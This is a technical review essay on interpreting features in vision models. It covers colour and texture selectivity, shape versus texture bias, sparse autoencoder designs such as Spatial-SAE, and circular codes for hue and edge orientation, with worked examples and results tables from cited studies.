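It treats neurons with α above 0.25 as highly colour-selective and those with α below 0.1 as basically colour-blind. The invented latent has an α of 1 − 0.3/0.9, or 0.67, on pumpkins. But a unit that responded at 0.9 to orange pumpkins, 0.6 to grey pumpkins and 0 to cloth of any colour would have an α of 0.33 and also count as highly colour-selective. The index measures how much the response falls when colour is removed, but it cannot show that colour alone can produce a response, so the test also needs the cloth.

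Rafegas and colleagues instead gave each neuron separate scores for colour and object class, and their examples include a neuron for red mushrooms. They based the colour score on an average of the neuron's top-activating images, which comes out greyish if the colours vary. The class score is (N − M)/(N − 1), where N is the number of images and M is the smallest number of classes that accounts for a set share of the total activation. If the orange latent had 100 top-activating images and needed all four of its classes to reach that share, its class score would be 96/99, or 0.97. It could score highly for both colour and class, but the scores don't measure whether either one alone is enough to activate it.

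A grey version should keep the brightness of the original, or the test can't separate the effect of colour from that of lightness. The background should also be neutral. In *Color in Visual-Language Models*, Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025) tested CLIP on simple shapes against plain backgrounds and had it choose a colour name to complete "The color of the object is". When the shape was white, grey or black and the background was coloured, CLIP chose the background colour more than 99% of the time. A pumpkin also differs from cloth in shape, texture and material, so an object effect of 0.3 does not show which of these the latent responds to. Researchers would need to test more objects, such as a smooth plastic pumpkin, to find out.

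### Colour units in CLIP

The unit may also respond to writing, as some colour neurons in CLIP do, although the pumpkins and foxes do not suggest this. Arias and colleagues studied a version of CLIP with a convolutional image encoder. They made 495,000 images of colour names, such as the word "green" in red letters on a blue background, and grouped neurons by what their top-activating images had in common. Some neurons responded to one colour, whether it appeared in the letters or the background. Others responded to one colour word, whatever the colour of its letters. "Multimodal" colour neurons responded to a particular colour as a background, as a letter colour and as a written word. These neurons appeared in fairly early layers, whereas earlier work had found multimodal neurons in deep layers.

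*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) describes a CLIP neuron that fires on the colour yellow and on images of the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". If we label this neuron "yellow" and mean a range of hues, the label does not predict that it will fire on the word "banana" in black letters. If we mean the general idea of yellow, including things that people associate with the colour, the label fits better but is harder to disprove. A useful test would be to show the model images of the names of other yellow things, such as "canary" and "mustard".

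*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports a latent for blondeness, a colour tied to one kind of thing. The latent's top-activating images come from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. If the latent fires on blond hair but not on dark hair or straw-coloured cloth, a recolouring test should show a large interaction between colour and object. We can't tell from the portraits alone whether it is this selective, since they contain few straw-coloured things other than hair. The latent might also respond to wheat fields and sand in a more varied collection.

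### Where orange begins and ends

Even a pure colour feature would not match the word "orange" exactly, because people do not agree on a sharp boundary for the colour. *Beyond Color Geometry* (Igali and Shamoi, 2026) uses a model of human colour naming, based on a survey of 2,496 people, with 86 overlapping categories. Each colour belongs to each category to some degree, which is the product of its scores for hue, saturation and intensity. For example, a reddish orange that scores 0.7 for hue, 0.9 for saturation and 1 for intensity has a membership of 0.63 in an orange category, and it can also belong partly to a red one. A latent whose response fades gradually from orange towards red may therefore follow the human concept closely. Whether one direction can represent hue, which varies continuously, is a separate question.

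Brown complicates the label further. De Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022) note in *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* that orange and brown differ only in relative luminance, which is how bright a colour is compared with its surroundings. A latent that responded to hue and ignored brightness might fire on both traffic cones and chocolate. Many people would see two colours in its top-activating images, although the latent responds to a single property.

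People also associate each colour with several concepts, some more strongly than others. In *Context Matters*, Mukherjee, Yin and colleagues (2021) asked students to rate how much they associated each of 71 colours with five of 20 concepts, which included peach, celery, driving and comfort. Students associated peach and celery strongly with particular colours, while their ratings for driving and comfort were much more even across colours. A concept can also have several colours, such as red and green for watermelon.

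The association people use depends on the alternatives. Mukherjee and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants had to decide which of two coloured bins was for trash, knowing the other was for paper. They associated trash more strongly with white than with purple, but when the bins were white and purple, they chose purple for trash because they associated white even more strongly with paper. Similarly, people labelling units from a list might call the orange latent "autumn" if another unit already had the label "orange". Automated labelling is unlikely to avoid the problem, because AI models learn similar associations. *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* (2026) found that GPT-4's ratings correlate strongly with people's.

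### Colour categories in networks trained to recognise objects

A network might learn something like the human category "orange" without being given colour names. de Vries and colleagues tested this in ResNet-18, a convolutional network trained to recognise objects. They replaced its output layer and trained only the new one to classify images of a single coloured word by which of a few narrow bands of hue the colour came from. They then showed the network words in every hue and recorded where its answers switched from one band to the next. They repeated this with four to nine bands, moving the bands gradually around the hue circle each time.

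Many of the switching points stayed roughly in place when the bands moved, and together they divided the hue circle into about seven regions. If the network represented hue as a smooth continuum, the points should have moved with the bands. The results overlapped 74% with a simulation of a network that had fixed categories and 48% with a simulation in which the borders moved. The results differed significantly from both simulations, so the representation was partly but not strictly categorical. Ten people who matched colours in a similar task had comparable borders, with narrow categories between red and yellow and a broad green one.

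The training task also mattered. When de Vries and colleagues trained the same architecture on the same images to distinguish natural from man-made scenes, the network's colour borders looked much less like those between human colour categories. Since the images were the same, the difference suggests that learning to recognise objects encourages these categories.

Another of their experiments resembles the recolouring test. They coloured simple drawings of 14 objects, using a narrow band of hue for each object and placing two objects in each of the seven colour categories. They trained a new output layer to recognise the objects, then tested it on the same kinds of drawings in every hue. Accuracy stayed high within an object's colour category and usually fell steeply outside it. The new layer used colour to separate objects from different categories and shape to separate the two objects within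 one. This shows that the network's last layer contains usable information about both, but not that any single neuron stands for orange, because the new output layer could combine many neurons.

Igali and Shamoi compared eleven newer vision transformers, including versions of CLIP and DINOv2, with their model of human colour naming. They used 330 standard colours, shown as flat patches and as shaded spheres, and measured whether pairs of colours that people name similarly also have similar activation vectors, after controlling for the physical distance between the colours. On the spheres, two masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of images, had correlations of about 0.46. The best of the others reached 0.28, and the two CLIP models from OpenAI about 0.2. All eleven grouped the colours into broad categories about equally well, so they differed mainly in how they represented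 a colour's partial membership in a category. The models also differ in training data and size, and Igali and Shamoi do not attribute the results to the training method alone.

In their second experiment, they trained simple classifiers to predict the colour of the main object and, separately, of the background from each model's representations of 7,744 photographs. For models trained with captions, such as CLIP, accuracy was 12 to 14 percentage points higher for the object than for the background. For masked autoencoders, the gap was 2 points or less. An orange traffic cone might therefore activate a CLIP latent for orange more than an orange wall of the same size.

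Arias and colleagues got an apparently opposite result with simple shapes. When both the shape and the background were coloured and the text labels were only colour names, CLIP matched the image to the background colour 79% of the time. But their images had no recognisable objects, and the backgrounds probably covered a larger area than the shapes. They also measured which colour name best matches the image, whereas the other study measured which colours can be recovered from the representation. To learn what a particular latent does, researchers would have to vary the size of the orange area independently of whether it belongs to an object.

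### LucidPPN: separating colour by design

All these tests are attempts to separate colour from other properties after training. Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues (2025) instead built LucidPPN, an image classifier that processes colour separately from the start. It is a prototypical-parts network, which classifies an image by comparing parts of the image with parts the network has learned for each class, such as the head of a particular bird species.

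One branch of LucidPPN receives a grey version of the image, so it can use shape and texture but not hue. The other receives a small colour version and processes each pixel separately, so it cannot detect shapes or patterns. Each branch maps how closely every location resembles each prototype, or learned part. LucidPPN multiplies the two maps, takes the highest value for each part, and averages these values to score a class. If a bird's head scores 0.9 for shape and texture and 0.8 for colour, its combined score is 0.72. During training, a separate network, PDiscoNet, outlines the parts so that, for example, the first prototype of every species is its head and the second its belly.

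Colour and shape still interact in the combined score, even though the branches are separate. If a pumpkin scores 0.9 for shape and cloth 0.1, while orange scores 1 for colour and grey 0.2, the products are 0.9 for the orange pumpkin, 0.18 for the grey pumpkin, 0.1 for the orange cloth and 0.02 for the grey cloth. Changing grey to orange adds 0.72 to the pumpkin's score but only 0.08 to the cloth's, which gives an interaction of 0.64. LucidPPN's advantage is that users can see both scores before they are multiplied.

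Pach and colleagues compared its accuracy with that of earlier prototypical-parts networks, including PIP-Net and ProtoPool. They also trained a single-branch version that receives ordinary colour images and uses the same outlines of parts. The figures are percentages of correctly classified images:

| Dataset | ProtoPool | PIP-Net | LucidPPN | Single branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 85.5 | 84.3 | 81.5 | 86.6 |
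| Cars | 88.9 | 88.2 | 91.6 | 91.9 |
| Dogs | 71.7 | 80.8 | 79.4 | 82.7 |
| Flowers | 92.7 | 91.8 | 95.0 | 95.6 |

LucidPPN beat the earlier networks on cars and flowers, but the single-branch version was more accurate than LucidPPN on all four datasets. The single-branch version is the fairest comparison because it differs mainly in not separating colour. By this comparison, separating colour lowered accuracy by 5.1 percentage points on birds, 3.3 on dogs and less than 1 on cars and flowers.

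The separation made LucidPPN less dependent on colour. When Pach and colleagues randomly changed the hues of the bird photographs while preserving their brightness, PIP-Net's accuracy fell from 83.9% to 53.0% and LucidPPN's from 81.9% to 71.7%. The grey branch alone stayed at 80.3% because the change barely affects its input.

The user studies gave mixed results on whether the separation helps people. In the first, 90 participants saw a network's evidence for its two most likely classes, without numerical scores, and guessed which one it had chosen. Those who saw LucidPPN's evidence were right 67.9% of the time, compared with 60.0% for PIP-Net. But participants who saw evidence from the single-branch version did about as well, at 69.9%. Pach and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit came from matching parts across classes, which both versions do.

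In the second study, 40 participants judged how much colour had influenced LucidPPN's decisions. Those who saw only the pictures were right 49.5% of the time, about chance, even though the pictures showed grey and coloured examples separately. Those who also saw each branch's numerical scores were right 60.9% of the time. People had trouble judging the role of colour from example images even when the network had separated it, so they are unlikely to do better with the top-activating images of an ordinary latent. LucidPPN also leaves texture and shape together in the grey branch, and Pach and colleagues list separating them as a goal for future work.

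## Why are texture features hard to pin to one meaning?

LucidPPN can isolate colour pixel by pixel, but texture is a statistical pattern over an area, and researchers disagree about which patterns count. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) defines a texture as a region whose statistics stay the same from place to place, so many bottles side by side are a texture, while a single bottle is an object. (CNNs are convolutional networks, and ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs.) *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) requires a pattern that repeats within patches of various sizes, as in a honeycomb. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) also counts fine surface detail as texture.

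Whether a patch contains a texture also depends on scale. In a close-up of a dog, a single hair may cross a whole patch, so the patch contains an edge. From a few metres away, a patch of the same size covers dozens of hairs and contains a texture. From across a park, the hairs merge into flat brown. A unit for fine parallel strokes should fire mainly on the second photograph, while a unit for dogs should fire on all three. The range of distances in a unit's top-activating images is therefore a useful clue to its meaning.

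Texture is evidence of both what a thing is made of and what kind of thing it is, so a "fur" unit may respond to fine parallel strokes, soft material or mammals. Researchers could test the unit on brushed steel, which has the strokes but isn't soft; a fleece blanket, which is soft but has no strokes; and an elephant, which is a mammal with neither. Texture is harder to edit on its own than colour, however. Turning a photograph grey leaves its shapes and patterns nearly intact, whereas removing a dog's fur also changes its edges, shading and apparent material.

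Small patterns can be strong evidence of what an image shows. Geirhos and colleagues tested a version of the BagNet network that can only use patterns up to 9 by 9 pixels. It placed the correct class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. A unit that helps a network recognise dogs may therefore do so largely by detecting fur.

### Preferring texture and relying on it

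Geirhos and colleagues tested whether networks recognise objects by texture or by shape. They combined 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures, from 16 categories, using style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one image with the surface patterns of another. This gave 1,280 "cue-conflict" images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and four networks assigned each image to one of the 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 did so 22.1% of the time. The other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%.

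Changing the training images can reverse a network's preference for texture without changing its architecture. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. When shape and texture conflicted, a ResNet-50 trained on this Stylized-ImageNet classified images by shape 81% of the time.

Burgert and colleagues raised three objections to the cue-conflict images and the method for collecting people's responses. Style transfer carried over colour and pieces of outline along with the texture. It also applied the texture to the background, so the texture took up more of the image than the shape did. And people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

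Their own experiment removed one cue at a time and measured how much of its original accuracy a network kept. To disrupt global shape, they cut each image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. For local shape they used a 6 by 6 grid. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but largely preserves edges, and removed colour by turning the image grey. Twenty people took the same test. The figures are percentages of original accuracy:

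| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance. The result also depends on the type of image. Networks trained on aerial and satellite images lost much more accuracy when texture was reduced, perhaps because classes such as fields consist largely of texture.

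The cue-conflict experiment measures which cue determines a network's answer when two cues point to different classes, while the suppression experiment measures how much the network relies on each cue in an otherwise ordinary image. A network that could recognise a cat from either its fur or its outline, but followed the fur when the two conflicted, would show a complete texture bias in the cue-conflict experiment and no reliance on texture in the suppression experiment.

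The experiments also separate texture from shape differently. A 6 by 6 grid cuts a 224-pixel image into squares about 37 pixels wide. Shuffling these squares breaks up a dog's ear, but also any pattern that repeats over longer distances, such as the blotches on a giraffe in close-up. Some of what Burgert and colleagues call local shape may therefore be coarse texture. Their edits also differed in strength. By their own measures, the smoothing filter left 52% of the texture, while shuffling the 6 by 6 grid left only 18% of the shape.

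Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this imbalance. They measured the damage an edit does with an index:

SDI = 1 − (J after the edit ÷ J before the edit)

Here J is the spread between categories divided by the spread within them, calculated from simple hand-designed image features. An SDI of 0 means the categories are as easy to tell apart as before the edit. When Jiang and colleagues compared edits with similar SDI values, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring than from distorting the shape, which suggests the networks rely more on texture. But Jiang and colleagues also used different edits from the earlier study. Their blur affects edges and surfaces alike, and a typical setting reduced one measure of shape to 57% of its original value. Some of the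 accuracy lost to blurring may therefore come from damage to shape.

Kim and colleagues made cleaner images of shape and texture cues. On these, ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, where 0.5 means no preference, compared with 0.77 on the original cue-conflict images. They also asked 88 people to identify the classes and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. On the cue-conflict images, agreement was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture. On the new images, it was 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. People agreed less about textures even though Kim and colleagues had chosen classes with distinctive ones, so labels for texture units are likely to depend on who writes them.

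Shape and texture need not compete. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tests models on pairs of images. Both images in a pair are made from the same 16 square pieces, arranged, for example, as a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. A model scores only if it recognises both, so it cannot succeed by texture alone. Two vision transformers with nearly equal accuracy on ImageNet scored 24% and 78%. Training on stylised images raised the preference for shape but barely changed this score. *The Shape of Events* (2026) also reports that a network trained on Stylized-ImageNet is about as sensitive to shuffled patches as an ordinary one. A network's preference for shape can therefore increase because it uses texture less, without the network becoming better at recognising shape.

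All these experiments measure a network's answers, and a network that relies on texture could still represent it across many polysemantic neurons. Doshi and colleagues also looked inside DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. When they stopped patches in its middle layers from exchanging information over more than one or two steps, its score fell sharply. The activation vector for a furry patch may therefore carry information about the whole animal, which would make it harder to tell whether a unit there represents fur or dogs.

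### How sparse autoencoders break up regions

Even if a model represents fur clearly, an SAE may not give it a single latent. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) describe latents whose maps have holes inside the object they should cover, and regions in which different latents represent neighbouring patches. They attribute part of this to the standard loss, which is a sum over patches:

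loss = Σᵢ (‖vᵢ − v̂ᵢ‖² + λ‖zᵢ‖₁)

For patch i, vᵢ is the activation vector, v̂ᵢ is its reconstruction and zᵢ is the list of latent activations. No term in the loss involves more than one patch, so the loss would stay the same if a photograph's patches were shuffled along with their latent activations. The same numbers would be added in a different order.

The loss treats the latents of different patches as statistically independent. But neighbouring patches usually belong to the same object or surface, and their activation vectors reflect this. Mencattini and colleagues found that in DINOv2, a patch's neighbours predict its vector better than an equal number of patches drawn at random from the same image. Nearby patches were also more similar than distant ones in every layer they measured, from the first to the last.

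A strip of four patches illustrates the problem. The first three show fur and the last shows a wall. An SAE could represent the fur with one latent, A, or divide it between two latents, B and C:

| Latent | Fur | Fur | Fur | Wall | Sum of squared differences between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

If both solutions reconstruct the vectors equally well, they have the same standard loss, because each furry patch has one active latent either way. But the differences in the last column add up to 1 for the single latent and 5 for the divided pair.

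### A smooth code and a local remainder

Mencattini and colleagues built this comparison into a new design, Spatial-SAE. It represents each patch with a smooth code s, which should resemble the codes of neighbouring patches, and a local code r for whatever remains. The smooth code might represent a wall, and the local code a thin pole in front of it. Training adds a penalty for each:

smooth penalty = Σ‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖²

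local penalty = κΣ‖rᵢ‖² − Σ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖²

The sums of differences run over pairs of neighbouring patches, and κ is a constant that keeps the local penalty from falling below zero. The minus sign makes the penalty on the local code smaller when the code contrasts with its surroundings. In the four-patch strip, κ is about 3.41. A local latent active only on the second patch has a penalty of 3.41 − 2, or 1.41. One active on all three furry patches has a penalty of 10.24 − 1, or 9.24, which is more than twice as much per patch.

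The encoder first estimates the smooth code from the 12 patches within two steps of the target, weighting them by attention and leaving out the target itself. It then subtracts the smooth reconstruction from the target's activation vector and computes the local code from the difference. The final reconstruction is the sum of the smooth and local reconstructions. In the TopK version, which has a fixed quota of active latents, each patch has up to 14 smooth latents and two local ones, chosen from 3,072 in total.

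### Results on DINOv2

Mencattini and colleagues tested the design on DINOv2's activations for photographs from ADE20K, a dataset in which every pixel has a label such as "grass" or "ceiling". They used two main measures.

Normalised F1 measures how well individual latents match labelled classes. For each class, it is the F1 of the latent whose active patches best match the labelled area, divided by the F1 of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the same activation vectors to recognise the class. If the probe has an F1 of 0.80 for grass and the best latent 0.46, the result is 57.5%. The overall score is the average over classes for which the probe's F1 exceeds 0.6. Dividing by the probe's F1 avoids penalising the SAE for information that is hard to read from DINOv2 itself.

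Region coherence is calculated from all the latents together. It is the average cosine similarity between the codes of two patches in the same labelled region minus the average for two patches in different regions, with the difference multiplied by 100. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Mencattini and colleagues compared pairs the same distance apart, because patches in the same region tend to be closer together. If patches three steps apart have an average similarity of 0.40 within regions and 0.14 between them, the coherence at that distance is 26.

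The spatial TopK SAE had a higher normalised F1 than the standard version (65.4 versus 57.5) and higher region coherence (25.9 versus 15.5). But its R², the percentage of variation in the activation vectors that the SAE reconstructs, was lower (52.4 versus 70.4). The other three types differ in how they limit the number of active latents. BatchTopK applies its quota to a whole batch of patches, ReLU uses the penalty in the standard loss, and JumpReLU adds a learned firing threshold for each latent. All averaged about 16 active latents per patch.

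| Type | Normalised F1, standard | Normalised F1, spatial | R², standard | R², spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 57.5 | 65.4 | 70.4 | 52.4 |
| BatchTopK | 55.9 | 60.3 | 69.2 | 52.4 |
| ReLU | 50.5 | 55.5 | 53.7 | 39.1 |
| JumpReLU | 52.1 | 56.7 | 52.2 | 41.4 |

Mencattini and colleagues expected reconstruction to get somewhat worse, since they argue that it trades off against monosemanticity. But poorer reconstruction alone does not explain the better match, because halving the quota of the standard TopK SAE reduced its R² to 61.1 and left its normalised F1 almost unchanged, at 58.0. Without further tuning, normalised F1 also rose by 1.4 to 7.1 points on COCO-Stuff, another dataset with labels for every pixel.

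Reconstruction worsened most for variation between nearby patches, which Mencattini and colleagues regard as less important for concepts. This seems reasonable for fine textures such as fur, which looks much the same in every 14-pixel patch. But a coarse texture can alternate from patch to patch. If a giraffe's blotches are wider than a patch, some patches contain only brown and others contain mostly the pale lines between the blotches. The smooth penalty favours a latent that covers the whole hide over one that follows the pattern.

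### Results on synthetic data

Nobody has a complete list of DINOv2's features, so Mencattini and colleagues also generated artificial activation vectors from known concepts on a 16 by 16 grid. Some concepts covered connected areas and others appeared in small spots. They trained 300 matched pairs of SAEs of each type and counted how often the spatial version did better. F1 here measures how accurately the latents recover where the true concepts are active.

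| Type | Better F1 | Less polysemantic | Better reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| BatchTopK | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| ReLU | 85.0% | 87.7% | 0% |
| JumpReLU | 100% | 96.0% | 100% |

JumpReLU is the exception, because its spatial version also reconstructed the data better in every pair. The trade-off is therefore not inevitable in this artificial setting. On DINOv2, however, the spatial JumpReLU SAE lost about 11 points of R².

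The synthetic tests also favoured the spatial SAEs, which received the true smooth and local parts of the data separately, while the standard SAEs received only their sum. A further experiment with TopK SAEs measured the effect of this access separately from that of the spatial penalty. Access alone was enough to beat the standard SAE on F1 in 98% of 159 configurations. Adding a weak penalty improved F1 further in 91% of them, but a strong one did so in only 79%. The penalty seems to help, but less than the win rates in the table suggest. The DINOv2 results are better evidence for the practical method, because the encoder there had to estimate both parts from the activation vectors.

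### Cleaner meaning or cleaner outline?

A latent can cover a region neatly without having one meaning. In an ADE20K experiment, Mencattini and colleagues raised an already strong spatial penalty tenfold. Region coherence rose by a median of 16 points, while normalised F1 fell by 43. The codes followed the regions more closely even though individual latents matched the classes less well, so region coherence alone is weak evidence of monosemanticity.

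Normalised F1 is more informative, but it can also miss a latent's second meaning, because Mencattini and colleagues calculate each class's F1 only on images that contain the class. A latent that fired on grass in photographs of lawns, and on fur in photographs without grass, could still have a perfect F1 for grass. The labels also name objects and parts of scenes rather than textures, so a latent that matches the grass label might represent fine green blades, a soft plant surface or lawns.

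A language model rated how consistently each latent marks one concept, and these ratings also improved for all four types. On COCO-Stuff, they rose by 0.14 to 0.73 points on a ten-point scale. These ratings are more direct evidence about meaning because the model compared seven images for each latent, though a neater outline may also have made the concept easier to recognise.

Another method shows a similar gap between how well latents fit regions and how consistent their meaning is. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, group patches into regions by how close they are and how much they attend to one another. They then train an SAE with penalties that encourage each latent to cover only a few regions, each in full. In one of their examples, a latent for a park bench also fired on the grass around it. The overlap between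 latents and regions improved by 6.06% on average, but the MonoSemanticity score improved by only 2.37%. The two scales are not strictly comparable, but the larger gain was in overlap, which is closer to what the penalties target. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) adapts these penalties to depend less on the size of each region, which changes how latents cover regions but does not require those regions to share a meaning across images.

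A smoother map can remove useful evidence about what a texture latent represents. In a photo of a dog, the fur and the dog have nearly the same outline and differ mainly at the nose, eyes and collar. A latent that skips those patches is probably responding to fur, in which case the holes in its map are correct. Spatial-SAE estimates the smooth code without using the target patch, so a nose surrounded by fur could also activate the fur latent and make its map look more like a map of a dog. Researchers could distinguish the two meanings by testing the latent on a fur coat and a hairless dog. A fur latent should fire on the coat but not on the dog, whether or not its map has holes.

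## Can one direction represent edge orientation or hue?

The linear representation hypothesis gives each feature a direction and a strength. This suits a property that comes in amounts, such as fur. A patch can contain more or less fur, so a latent for fur can respond strongly or weakly. It does not suit the angle of the strokes of fur, because strokes at 80 degrees do not have more of anything than strokes at 40 degrees.

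An angle t needs two coordinates, (cos t, sin t), which place it on a circle. Projecting onto a direction aligned with 0 degrees gives only cos t, which is 0.5 at both 60 and −60 degrees, so it doesn't distinguish them. Projecting onto a second direction, at right angles to the first, gives sin t, which does distinguish them because it is 0.87 at 60 degrees and −0.87 at −60 degrees. A different single direction would have the same problem as the first, because any value that changes smoothly with the angle and returns to its starting value after a full turn has to both rise and fall, so it passes through every intermediate value at least twice.

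Edge strength adds a further ambiguity. An edge of strength r at angle t has the coordinates (r cos t, r sin t), so a value of 0.5 along the first direction could come from a full-strength edge at 60 degrees or a half-strength edge at 0 degrees. Using both coordinates resolves this, because the distance from the origin gives the strength and the angle gives the orientation.

A single direction can still detect one narrow range of angles. If a latent fires only when its reading exceeds 0.9, it responds to full-strength edges within about 26 degrees of its preferred angle. A latent whose preferred angle is vertical can therefore mean "roughly vertical", though it cannot represent orientation in general.

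How far a pattern must rotate before it looks the same again depends on the pattern. An edge between a light and a dark region must rotate 360 degrees, because at 180 degrees the two sides have swapped. A plain line looks the same after 180 degrees, so a line at angle t from horizontal has coordinates (cos 2t, sin 2t). On this circle, a horizontal line is at (1, 0) and a vertical line is directly opposite, at (−1, 0).

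### Do vision models contain a hue circle?

On the standard colour wheel, hue runs from red at 0 degrees through yellow at 60, green at 120 and blue at 240, then back to red. A direction aligned with orange, at 30 degrees, would give 0.5 for both yellow-green at 90 and pink at 330. A threshold of 0.9 would exclude both and leave a usable orange detector, but it could not distinguish a reddish orange from an equally yellowish one.

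Some evidence suggests that models arrange hues in a loop. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) computed a vector for each of 100 evenly spaced hues in models that take both images and text. The vectors formed a closed loop, but not a perfect circle, because the vectors for hues that people call "green" were bunched tightly together. This fits the partly categorical colour representation that de Vries and colleagues found in ResNet-18.

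*On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026) describes similar results for image generators, which compress images with an autoencoder. When researchers gave Stable Diffusion's autoencoder patches of uniform colour, they found one axis for intensity and two for hue. But tests with grey patterns showed that one of the hue axes also carried information about shape. Another study found a colour space organised by hue, saturation and lightness in the autoencoder of FLUX, a different generator, and used it to change the colours of generated objects. Flat patches show where a model places each colour but not how it combines colour with the shapes and textures of a real photograph.

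### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) describes ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 that respond to curved lines. Each neuron prefers one orientation and fires gradually less as the curve rotates away from it, while brightness, texture and colour make little difference. The orientations cover the full 360 degrees because an arc that bulges upwards looks different from one that bulges downwards. If a neuron fires at half strength, the curve could have rotated in either direction, but the neurons that prefer the orientations on either side can show which.

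Ten curve-detecting neurons cover the full range of orientations only coarsely. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on the network's first five layers and tested their latents on artificial curves of many orientations. Some latents closely matched the known neurons, while others responded most strongly to orientations in the gaps between them.

Gorton also found that SAEs could split neurons with mixed responses into separate latents. One neuron detected boundaries but preferred those with fur on one side. It split mainly into a general boundary latent and a fur-specific one with the same orientation. Another neuron responded to curves at two very different orientations. It split into a latent for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. When Gorton increased the sparsity penalty, the third latent weakened and the other two strengthened,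 which suggests that the third latent's double response was partly a product of the SAE's settings. Gorton presents these as early examples and does not measure how common they are.

More detectors cover orientation more finely, but they also divide that one property among more units. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) looked for a single feature that covers the full circle of orientations. They replaced latents with blocks, which are small groups of directions that switch on together. One 16-dimensional block was active for curves of every orientation, and its activations formed a closed loop.

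They then divided the block's response into harmonics, which are waves that repeat once, twice, three times and so on during a full turn. The first harmonic distinguishes all orientations. The second takes the same value when a curve is turned by 180 degrees, and the third when it is turned by 120. Any response on a circle can be written as a sum of harmonics, so finding them proves little by itself. Fel and colleagues therefore passed two artificial signals through the same block, one containing only the first harmonic and one with added noise of matching strength. The figures are percentages of variance:

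| | Harmonic 1 | Harmonic 2 | Harmonic 3 | Harmonic 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's response to curves | 43.6 | 25.9 | 16.8 | 7.4 |
| Block's reconstruction of it | 58.9 | 18.3 | 12.0 | 7.2 |
| First harmonic only | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First harmonic plus noise | 65.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The higher harmonics are much too strong to be noise, and they are even stronger in the network itself. Some neurons in this layer respond the same way to a curve and to its 180-degree rotation, possibly because they respond to the second harmonic.

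Harmonics also allow narrower tuning. A direction that reads only cos t gives 0.87 at 30 degrees and 0.5 at 60. A direction that reads the average of cos t, cos 2t and cos 3t gives 0.46 and −0.33 at those angles, so it picks out a smaller range of orientations, though it still gives the same value at 30 and −30 degrees. But each harmonic needs two dimensions, so the first three occupy six, even though one number is enough to specify the angle.

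Fel and colleagues conclude that the neurons and the SAE latents are fragments of one continuous representation, and that the large number of latents comes from the SAE rather than the network. That seems right for the latents, but the neurons are harder to dismiss as fragments because InceptionV1 applies an activation function to each of them separately and later layers use the results. The block may better describe what the layer represents, while the neurons may better describe how the network computes it.

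### How a sparse autoencoder can represent a circle

A loop of curve activations is a concept manifold, a curved or multidimensional set of activations that represents the variations of one concept. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) model an activation vector as the sum of one point from each of a few manifolds. If every manifold is a straight ray, this model reduces to the linear representation hypothesis.

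They distinguish two ways for an SAE to represent a manifold. In global capture, a few latents span the whole manifold and fire together wherever the activation lies on it. Two perpendicular latents can do this for a hue circle if the SAE's constant offset shifts the circle so that neither activation has to be negative. Their activations are then 1 + cos t and 1 + sin t. In local tiling, each latent covers only part of the manifold, so that one fires for orange, another for yellow, and so on. For a circle of radius 1, the two solutions compare as follows:

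| Solution | Latents needed | Active for one hue | Largest squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 2 | Usually 2 | 0 |
| Local, one latent every 30 degrees | 12 | 1 | 0.07 |
| Local, one latent every 10 degrees | 36 | 1 | 0.008 |

The standard SAE loss penalises active latents but not the total number of latents. With enough latents, training can therefore favour tiling, which activates fewer latents per input and can make the error as small as needed. Tiling also makes individual latents look more monosemantic. A local latent for orange fires only on hues near orange, while each global latent fires at least weakly on almost every hue.

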